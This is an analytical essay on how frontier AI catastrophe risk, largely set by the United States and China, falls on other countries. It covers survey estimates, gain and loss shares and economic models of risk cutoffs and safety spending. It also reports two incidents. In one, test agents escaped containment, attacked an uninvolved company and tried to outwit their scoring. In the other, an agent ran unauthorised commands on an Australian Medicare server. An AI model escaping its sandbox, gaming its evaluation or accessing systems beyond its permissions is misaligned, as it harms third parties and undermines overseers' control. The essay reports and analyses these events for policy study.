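# AI catastrophe risk imposed across borders on countries that gain little

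## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and only those two governments can regulate the work where it happens. Many researchers in the field think this work could lead to an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity, up to extinction. The harm would extend to about 190 other states, which have no say in how fast the companies move or how careful they are.

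For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and judged users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the incentives are misaligned. The study compares roles rather than countries, but if nearly all developers are in two states, the same gap between responsibility and vulnerability exists between states.

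### Terms

Economists use the word *externality* for a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on other people and that the decision-maker doesn't take into account. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the fishermen downstream are harmed. If the fishermen live in another country, the externality crosses a border. AI risk is only partly external, since a catastrophe would also kill people in the developer country, the state that hosts the AI companies. A government in Washington or Beijing therefore has selfish reasons to be careful, but it ignores the losses and gains to everyone else. Whether it takes too much risk depends on how the losses and gains are divided between its own country and the rest of the world.

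A *global public good* is something that no country can be excluded from and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. The usual example is the eradication of smallpox, which benefits even the countries that paid nothing towards it. Research that lowers the chance of a worldwide AI catastrophe is also a global public good, and the standard prediction is that countries will supply too little of it because each hopes another will pay.

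The *risk cutoff* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a decision-maker still judges it worthwhile to go ahead. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a project brings a gain worth 5 if all goes well and a loss worth 95 if it does not. It breaks even where 5 × (1 − p) = 95 × p, so the cutoff is 5%. People do reason this way about AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey of national security professionals that included former senior US officials and retired flag officers, a majority placed the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of continuing to pursue global AI leadership. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey.)

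Working out a cutoff requires measuring deaths and wealth on the same scale. Economists usually do this with the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the money people would give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying has a VSL of $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that US agencies use roughly that figure, and calculates from it that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. This result calls for some caution because the VSL comes from choices about small risks, and nobody has observed what people would pay to avoid a large risk that hits everybody at once.

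The *risk-aversion coefficient*, gamma, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. In the usual formula, the value of one more dollar is proportional to consumption raised to the power of minus gamma. When a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if gamma is 1 and a quarter as much if gamma is 2, the figure Jones uses. If gamma is above 1, the formula implies that well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become, so past some level of risk no amount of growth can compensate for the chance of losing everything.

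*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) examines how much existential risk a benevolent social planner would accept in return for faster growth. This planner is in effect a *global planner*, an imagined decision-maker who counts gains and losses in every country. Growiec and Prettner find that if the risk of extinction cannot be eliminated, this planner may prefer to have no transformative AI (AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people). The result reverses only if well-being has no ceiling.

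### Routes to catastrophe

The route to catastrophe that AI researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which AI systems whose goals differ from their makers' gain so much power that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Another is misuse, in which a state, group or individual uses AI to design a pathogen or attack the computer networks a society depends on. The third is war between great powers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a US–China AI race could cause such a war by cutting the time for decisions in a crisis and by making each side fear that the other is about to gain a permanent lead.

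*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes accidents, such as a developer with a poor safety culture letting a dangerous model leak. Its example of the omicron variant of COVID-19 suggests that borders would give little protection. Omicron, which nobody designed to spread, reached about a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of being detected.

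In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to a Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The episode was nowhere near a catastrophe and is weak evidence about one, but it shows agents doing damage outside the organisation that ran them.

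### How likely experts think it is

No AI catastrophe has happened, so no probability can be calculated from past cases and every published one is an opinion. The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

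The individual answers behind the median ranged from 0% to 100% in the 2023 round. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its invitations. The answers also depend on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance by 2042 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance by 2098 when asked when machines could automate every occupation. A 56-year gap between such similar questions shows that these beliefs are not firm, and there is no reason to think the same researchers' beliefs about extinction are firmer.

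Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the question in the 2023 round favours alarming answers. The survey's lead author replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate how robust the method is. Both may have a point. Researchers seem to give a sizeable probability when asked for one, but seldom raise existential risk themselves. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named it as their main concern in reply to an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by a team that read thousands of free-text answers, likewise describes worries that are mostly immediate and social. These findings do not refute the 10% figure, because people can believe a risk is that likely and still worry more about immediate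 problems, though it would be strange to ignore a risk that large.

A more carefully designed survey produced a lower estimate for the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates were 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 1% and 10% if it is rapid. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this one excludes disempowerment without mass death and includes disasters from which humanity would recover. The panel of Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of $100 billion, which one severe hurricane can exceed, as a catastrophe, and it gave much higher figures, with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from 18 of 24 risks.

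Individual estimates vary even more widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at the developer Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives a figure of about 50% with no date attached. Growiec and Prettner list figures from above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky down to 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, and below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks used in current AI. They took the list from the website of a campaign to pause AI development, so it is best read as a rough guide to the range of positions.

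Growiec and Prettner split the probability of doom into four parts, which helps show where experts disagree. Transformative AI must arrive (probability p₁) and take over the main decisions (p₂). It must then either have the wrong goals from the start (p₃) or start with the right ones and resist correction when they go wrong later (p₄). The total is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Setting every term at one half, to represent knowing nothing, gives 19%. To reach a figure near zero, like LeCun's, Growiec and Prettner keep p₁ at one half and set each of the others at 1%. These values are their own guesses, since nobody has asked the experts for the components, but they suggest that someone can put the risk near zero and still give transformative AI an even chance of arriving. Other sceptics doubt that AI would change the world quickly. Rendall and colleagues, who are not sceptics themselves, report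 the objection that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Some of the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a very large one could happen.

Estimates of existential risk from AI depend as much on who is asked as on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began, about three times the mean among researchers in 2023. Forecasting platforms may give estimates that are too low, since a forecaster who predicts survival loses no points if everybody dies. Language models don't provide an independent check. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10.0%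 across 241 models, with little spread, and the most likely explanation is that the surveys were in the models' training data.

These numbers are good enough to rule out treating the risk as zero, but far too imprecise to settle whether it exceeds a given cutoff. LeCun's and Irving's figures differ by a factor of at least 5,000. Two governments with the same cutoff could still disagree about whether to go ahead because they listen to different experts.

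### Developer and outside countries

An outside country is one that hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model where it is built. Bolivia is clearly an outside country, unlike the United States and China, and several countries fall somewhere in between.

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and British law binds the people who work there. Its owner, Alphabet, is American and could move much of the work if Britain became too strict. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, tests leading models before release, but it does so with the companies' agreement. So Britain has inside knowledge of AI development and some power to obstruct it, but not enough to stop it.

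France is a different case because it has full authority over Mistral, a company based there that trains its own general-purpose models. But Mistral's models have trailed the leading American and Chinese models, so strict French rules would have little effect on the most advanced models. If Mistral caught up, France would become a developer country even if its laws stayed the same.

The Gulf states have money and electricity. Funds from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have bought stakes in American AI companies, and the region is building very large data centres. Host governments can in principle turn these data centres off, but the advanced chips inside them come from American firms and need American export licences, which gives the US government leverage over these projects.

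These differences can disappear when a developer country acts. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under that directive, Britain, France and the Emirates were all outside countries. It therefore seems best to treat "developer" and "outside" as the two ends of a scale, and to ask whether each country could prevent the training of a model, its sale at home, or neither. Middle powers are outside countries with enough wealth, market size or industrial position to influence developers, so they sit well away from the powerless end.

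### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about cross-border AI risk often shift between three questions that can have different answers. The first is what risk a developer country would choose in its own interest. The second is what would be best for everyone, counting every country's gains and losses. The third is who is entitled to decide.

Jones calculates that even for a representative American who cares nothing for foreigners or future generations, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tries. If he is right, a country that spends far less is failing its own citizens, even if harm to foreigners is ignored. So the risk a developer country takes may not be the risk its people would choose. Companies make many of the decisions, and they have their own interests.

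Growiec and Prettner's planner seeks what is best for everyone. Such a planner needs some way to weigh a gain in one place against a death in another, and choosing how to do so is a moral judgement as much as an economic one.

It is harder to calculate how much risk a country is entitled to impose on others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that where several groups could each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for all, even if most of the others disagree. Having the power to decide does not establish a right to do so. Suppose (the numbers are again illustrative) that a global planner would accept a 3% risk, a developer country goes ahead at 2%, and people in an outside country would accept no more than 0.5%. Although the risk is within the planner's limit, the outside country has grounds for complaint because others have put its people's lives at a risk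 they would have refused.

The developer country can reply that states expose one another to small risks all the time, from aircraft overhead to reactors near a frontier, and nobody thinks that each needs the consent of every neighbour. If consent were always necessary, any one state could veto almost anything. The disagreement is then about whether a risk to every nation's survival is different in kind or only larger. Money may not resolve this disagreement. Even if the developer country shared its gains so generously that every other country came out ahead on average, a government that had never agreed to the risk could still object that the choice was not the developer's to make.

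## Who gains from frontier AI and who is exposed to its risks

A country's *gain share* is the fraction of the world's gains from AI that it receives, and its *loss share* is the fraction of the world's loss in an AI catastrophe that falls on it. There are no official figures for either, so estimates have to combine data on the AI industry, forecasts of national income and some guesswork about disasters that have not happened.

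### Where the industry is

About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to October 2026 estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. The estimates rest on customs records, which makes the Chinese figure less reliable. Smuggled chips may have made up about a third of China's capacity by the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's median estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own Chinese data as a lower bound because so little is public. Five US companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

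China does better on a count of models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics on AI, lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The list is hand-picked and gives a small model the same weight as a very large one.

Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, and 83% of it went to American ones. Chinese companies received less than 4%, though Stanford HAI warns that this excludes state money, including an estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Company values are harder to compare across countries because several leading developers are private, and outsiders learn their valuations only when they raise money. Stanford HAI's timeline of 2025 records valuations of $300 billion for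 OpenAI in March, $4 trillion for the chip designer Nvidia in July, and $183 billion for Anthropic in September, all of them American companies. China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

None of these figures measures a country's share of the gains from AI. A data centre in Virginia can serve a hospital in Nairobi, and money invested in a company is a cost until it earns a return. Treating the figures as shares of the gains would give the United States 70% to 80% of the world total, more than twice what income forecasts suggest.

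### What forecasts of income suggest

Seven economists at the International Monetary Fund have modelled the gains for each part of the world. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from estimates of how much AI will raise productivity in Britain over ten years, 1.3% in a low case and 3.4% in a high one. They then scale the British gain for each region:

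productivity gain = British gain × (E × P) ÷ (British E × British P) × A

E is exposure, the share of workers in occupations whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do. It is 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. P is preparedness, an average of scores for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. A is access, which equals 1 if a region can get whatever AI technology it wants. The economists feed the results into the IMF's model of the world economy, where higher productivity also brings more investment, and calculate how much larger GDP is after ten years.

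The table shows their results for the high case, with the low case in brackets. The last column is each region's size times its gain in the high case, as a share of the world total.

| Region | Share of world GDP | Gain in GDP after ten years | Share of world gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% (1.8%) | 32% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% (1.5%) | 19% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% (1.6%) | 19% |
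| China | 16.8% | 3.5% (1.2%) | 14% |
| Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% (1.0%) | 6% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% (1.1%) | 5% |
| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% (0.9%) | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 5.5% | 2.2% (0.7%) | 3% |

These numbers only partly support the premise that gains concentrate in the developer countries. The United States gets about a third of the world's gain with a quarter of the world's GDP. China gets slightly less than its share of GDP because so many of its people work in manufacturing, where AI helps less in this model. More than half of the gain goes to countries other than these two, mostly rich ones. The shares are almost the same in the low case.

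The method probably understates the American share, since the equation has no term for ownership. In the equation, AI raises productivity in each country as if it were a new idea that anyone could use, but in practice many users pay an American company. GDP also measures what a country produces rather than what its people keep, so profits that go to a foreign owner still count as a gain for the country where the work was done.

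The forecast is also about fairly ordinary AI. A rise of nearly 4% in world GDP over a decade is hard to reconcile with systems powerful enough to threaten humanity, and if such systems arrive, the size and distribution of the gains could be very different. Economists disagree widely even about ordinary AI. Cerutti and colleagues cite two estimates of the ten-year productivity gain in the United States that use the same basic framework. One is 0.7%, and the other has a median of 6.8%.

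Figures on AI use point to the same gap between rich and poor countries. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), reports that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years and that nearly 70% of them live in developing countries. But only about 5% of people in many low-income countries use it, compared with two in three in some rich ones. The UNDP warns that this gap could widen inequality between countries. Its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Schellekens (2025), is wary of forecasts.

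### How gains reach outside countries

The simplest way other countries gain from frontier AI is through cheap access. Stanford HAI estimates that in early 2026, when most generative AI tools were free or nearly free, they were worth $172 billion a year more to American users than those users paid, a difference economists call *consumer surplus*. Foreign users pay similarly low prices, and adoption is higher in many other countries. About 28% of Americans had adopted generative AI, which ranked the United States 24th in the world, compared with 61% of people in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates.

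Some developers publish *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after paid access through the developer's servers. Cerutti and colleagues see some hope for poorer countries in DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model at reportedly far lower cost than its rivals. They compare this with M-Pesa, the Kenyan system for sending money by mobile phone, which reached people who had never had a bank branch nearby. Open models also put pressure on prices, because competitors can't charge much when a free model is nearly as good as the best one. More of the gain then goes to users, wherever they live.

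Medicine could matter more than either, and GDP is a poor measure of its benefits. If AI leads to a cheap treatment for a common disease, most of the benefit would go to people outside the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's population. Jones's figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk of death implies that people value survival very highly relative to income, so a few large medical advances could be worth more than all the growth in the table. But we can only guess how many advances AI will produce, and a treatment priced at $100,000 a year would help few people in Malawi.

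Outside countries also sell the equipment. Exports of AI-related goods came to $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of world trade, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Trade summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Asia supplied 65% of these exports, and Taiwan alone supplied 12%. The category includes many electronics that would sell without AI, so these figures overstate how much of the trade depends on the AI boom.

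Foreigners also own part of the industry. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports that American AI firms received $194 billion of venture capital in 2025, while American investors supplied $124 billion to AI firms worldwide. By those figures, foreigners provided at least $70 billion, over a third of what the American firms raised. The true share may be lower, because the OECD's totals for money received and money supplied do not match. Owning a stake does not in itself give investors a vote on safety. The returns go mainly to countries with savings to invest, which again leaves out the poorest.

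### How outside countries lose

India and the Philippines earn much of their foreign income from software work and call centres, both of which involve tasks that AI already does well. Stanford HAI reports productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development. It also reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024. An employer that needs fewer junior programmers in Texas may also need fewer in Bangalore. Demand for programmers could instead rise if cheaper software makes people want much more of it. The model used by Cerutti and colleagues can't show which is more likely because it leaves out unemployment, but they cite earlier work on robots in which developing countries' GDP could fall while rich countries gained.

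Countries that import AI also lose part of the gains as profits to foreign developers. When a Brazilian bank pays for an American model and lays off some of its clerks, the bank saves money, but part of what it used to pay in local wages now goes abroad. Brazil can tax the bank more easily than the model's developer, so it may struggle to compensate the clerks. This loss depends on how much developers can charge. It would be small if several companies competed closely, and could be very large if one were far ahead.

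Outside countries can also lose access quickly, as they did when the American directive of June 2026 cut off all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. In another scenario, Cerutti and colleagues halve the productivity gain in low-income countries and in every emerging market except China, to represent limits on chips, data and technology. GDP in these countries then rises by about one percentage point less, a loss of about a third of their gain. The American gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries. The American share of the world's gain rises only from 32% to about 34%, because the economies that lose access are small.

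### Disasters that hit some countries harder

If AI caused human extinction, the United States would suffer about 4% of the deaths, China 17% and the rest of the world 79%, in line with their populations. A permanent loss of control to AI systems would probably affect all countries in much the same way.

If someone used AI to design a pathogen, countries with few hospitals, few laboratories and no vaccine factories would probably suffer more deaths per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses. But COVID-19 mainly killed old people, who make up a larger share of the population in rich countries, so a weak health system does not always mean a higher death rate.

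For a similar reason, it is unclear which countries cyberattacks would hurt most. A country with few security specialists is easier to attack and slower to recover. But a country that runs its payments, hospitals and power grid over networks has more to lose when they fail, so the same kind of attack might do less damage in rural Chad than in Denmark. Low-income countries score less than half as high as advanced economies on the preparedness index that Cerutti and colleagues use. The index includes digital infrastructure and skills, which a country needs for defence as much as for growth, so the countries that stand to gain least from AI may also be least able to protect themselves from it.

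A war between the United States and China over AI would reverse the pattern, at least at first, because the two developer countries would be the main targets. Other countries would suffer from lost trade and, if the war went nuclear, from failed harvests. Those that import most of their food would be in the greatest danger.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In a small case from 2026, frontier AI did documented harm across a border. Australia's public health insurance, Medicare, has a website where researchers can look up statistics. Early on 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in California), OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent, a system that works through a task on its own, and had asked it to research medical spending.

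Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

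OpenAI's security team had noted the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company told nobody in Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he announced the breach on 24 September.

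The Australian government played down the damage. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agents' contact with three other government websites had been entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The number of sites known to be affected later grew. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

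Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the hearing and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected. He agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which had let it tell the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that Kwon supported a framework for mandatory disclosure. The Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

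The breach is better evidence of who finds out about an incident, and when, than of the risk of catastrophe. The agent was looking for statistics, the damage was slight and easy to repair, and an outdated portal made the intrusion easier, so nobody can infer from it how likely an agent is to cause mass deaths, or whether it would try. Australia had no part in the test and no means of stopping it, and it learned of the breach only because an American company decided to send an email. A more dangerous event might be harder to overlook, but its first warning signs could sit in a developer's logs for just as long.

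Australia is also a rich ally of the United States, with a capable cyber agency and a market that OpenAI wants to keep. It received an apology, a visit from an executive and a change in procedure, but a poorer country might not have been listened to.

### Rough gain and loss shares

The IMF model's 32% is a reasonable starting point for the American share of the gains. Two adjustments with illustrative numbers suggest a range, each changing how half of the gains are divided and leaving the other half to follow the IMF forecast. If the adjusted half is profits and Americans receive 70% of them, the American share is 51%. If it is longer and healthier lives, spread evenly over the world's people, the American share is 18%. China's share stays between about 12% and 16% under the same adjustments, if it receives 10% of the profits in the first case.

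A country's share of the losses depends on whether one counts lives or output. The United States has 4% of the world's people and 25% of world GDP, while China has about 17% of each. The table rounds these numbers and widens the range for China a little because the data on China are worse.

| | Gain share | Loss share in lives | Loss share in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20–50% | 4% | 25% |
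| China | 10–20% | 17% | 17% |
| All other countries | 35–65% | 79% | 58% |

If each life counts equally, the United States' share of the gains from frontier AI is between 5 and 12 times its share of the losses. If losses are measured in output, the two shares are close, and the gain share could be smaller. The claim that the United States gains much more than it stands to lose therefore depends heavily on how one values lives in rich and poor countries. China shows no clear gap on either measure. The imbalance looks worst for countries like India, which has about 18% of the world's people and belongs to a group of emerging economies that together receive about 6% of the gains.

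These ranges are judgements, not statistical intervals, and the gain shares are less certain than the loss shares. The gain shares assume that several companies compete and that most people keep some access to their models. If one American or Chinese company pulled far ahead and kept its best systems to itself, its country's share of the gains could go well above the top of the range. The loss shares are more certain for extinction than for smaller catastrophes, because a pandemic or a war could harm one group of countries far more than others.

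## The risk one developer country would accept and the risk a global planner would

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long humanity should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his model, AI raises consumption growth to g per year, and each year it runs carries a probability d of human extinction. People can switch it off at any time and keep their gains, so they choose only how many years to run it.

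The answer depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, because the usual VSL implies that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. One more year of AI costs people d × v in expected loss of life and brings them g in extra consumption, so they should continue while

d × v ≤ g

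With g = 10% and d = 1%, the left side starts at 6% and running the AI is worthwhile. But v rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. They should stop running the AI when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on gamma, the risk-aversion coefficient. If gamma is 1, consumption must rise 55-fold for v to go from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about 1 in 3. If gamma is 2, consumption must rise by 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. If gamma is 3, the total risk is 2%.

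Jones describes his values for d as "completely made up", and small changes in them matter a great deal. At d = 2%, the left side is 12% from the first day, and people should never switch the AI on, even if gamma is 1. Jones also assumes a growth rate five times the American average of the past 150 years, which favors AI.

### A single yes-or-no decision

In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first switch the AI on. This version is closer to a decision about whether to build a particular system. The table shows the risk cutoffs Jones calculates, assuming 2% growth without AI.

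| Gamma | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If gamma is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth barely raises the cutoff, because Americans are already fairly close to the ceiling on well-being. Longer lives raise the cutoff much more, because people can weigh extra years of life directly against the chance of losing the years they have. In the model, halving the death rate would extend life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

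Growiec and Prettner get a far lower cutoff, 0.28%, for a global planner with a gamma of 1.5 and growth of 30% a year. Most of the difference seems to come from how they measure well-being. Their results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive, at which their formula makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption instead, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 16%. People pay far less than 430 years of consumption for a year of life, so 0.28% is probably much too strict for a gamma of 1.5.

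None of these cutoffs depends on population size. A larger population loses more in a catastrophe but also gains more if all goes well, and the two effects cancel because the model assumes everyone shares gains and losses alike. This assumption is a reasonable simplification for a question about humanity as a whole, but it rules out any conflict between countries. Jones does note, however, that poorer people would accept more risk.

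### When countries share gains and losses unequally

Let G be what the world gains if AI goes well, L what it loses in a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. A global planner goes ahead if the expected gain, (1 − p)G, is larger than the expected loss, pL. This is the same as

p/(1 − p) < G/L

The one-off cutoff in Jones's model is a case of this rule, where L is the value of the future without AI and G is the amount AI would add to it. A cutoff of 4.9% means that the gain is worth about 5% of the value at risk.

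A selfish developer country counts only its own part of the gain, bG, and its own part of the loss, kL. It goes ahead if

p/(1 − p) < (b/k) × G/L

Suppose, for illustration, that the world would gain $100 trillion from AI and lose $9,900 trillion in a catastrophe. The developer country would get 60% of the gain and bear 25% of the loss. The planner's cutoff is then 1%, and since b/k is 2.4, the developer's cutoff is about 2.4%. At a risk of 2%, the developer country expects to gain about $9 trillion, while the rest of the world expects to lose about $109 trillion.

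If a selfish country's gain share equals its loss share (b = k), it chooses the same risk as the planner. A country with a quarter of the gains and a quarter of the losses weighs the two in the same proportion as the world does, so it reaches the same answer even if it doesn't care about foreigners. A selfish country takes too much risk only when its gain share is larger than its loss share. When its gain share is smaller, it is too careful and gives up a project that would have benefited the world.

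The other countries have the rest of the gain and the rest of the loss, so if the developer country would accept more risk than the planner, the others as a group would accept less. In the example, they have 40% of the gain and 75% of the loss, and their joint cutoff is about 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 1%, the project is good for the world but bad for the other countries as a group, though the developer country could in principle compensate them out of its gain. Above 1%, its expected gain is too small to compensate them.

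The United States has an estimated gain share of 20% to 50% and a loss share of 4% in lives or 25% in output. Counting losses in lives instead of output changes the planner's cutoff, but it doesn't make a selfish American government more reckless. That government considers only what Americans would gain and lose, so its cutoff stays the same however others value foreign lives. The table takes the 4.9% from Jones's model, which uses American values, as the selfish American cutoff and calculates the planner's cutoff from it.

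| American gain share | American loss share | Selfish American cutoff | Planner's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% (output) | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 25% (output) | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 4% (lives) | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 4% (lives) | 4.9% | 0.4% |

In the first row, the United States takes slightly too little risk, and in the last it accepts about twelve times the planner's limit. The results in the lower rows depend on counting all lives equally but adding up gains in dollars, and giving more weight to poor people's gains would narrow the gap. China's share of the gains is close to its share of the losses on either measure, so a selfish Chinese government would set a limit fairly near the planner's.

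### Spending on safety

A government can also pay to make AI safer before it goes ahead. Suppose that each extra dollar of safety spending removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so that the risk falls exponentially:

p(x) = p₀ × e^(−ax)

Here x is spending, p₀ is the risk with no spending, and a measures how well the money works. The planner wants the lowest total of expected loss and cost, p(x)L + x. The total is lowest when one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when

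p = 1/(aL)

A selfish developer country pays the whole bill but avoids only its own part of the loss. It minimises p(x)kL + x, and stops at

p = 1/(akL)

The developer country therefore leaves 1/k times as much risk in place as the planner would, where k is the country's share of the loss. That is four times as much risk if its share is 25%, and 25 times as much if its share is 4%.

Suppose the risk starts at 1%, the world's possible loss is $9,900 trillion, and each halving of the risk costs $1 trillion. The planner spends about $6.1 trillion and reduces the risk to roughly 0.015%. The developer country, which would bear 25% of the loss, spends about $4.1 trillion and reduces the risk to about 0.06%. It spends about two thirds as much as the planner, and spending the other third would halve the risk twice more.

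The developer's share of the gains hardly affects this result. A catastrophe would destroy those gains too, which gives the developer a little more reason to prevent it, but in this example counting the lost gains reduces the multiple only from 4 to 3.9. So a country with equal shares of the gains and losses still spends too little on safety, even though it decides correctly whether to go ahead. I expect this to be the more lasting of the two problems, because countries could share the gains of AI more evenly, but no single country can have most of the world's people.

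The first distortion, in the decision to go ahead, matters more when a large part of the risk remains however much anyone spends. In the example, safety is cheap enough that the developer reduces the risk to far below everyone's cutoff, and the only remaining problem is that the risk is 0.06% when it could have been 0.015%.

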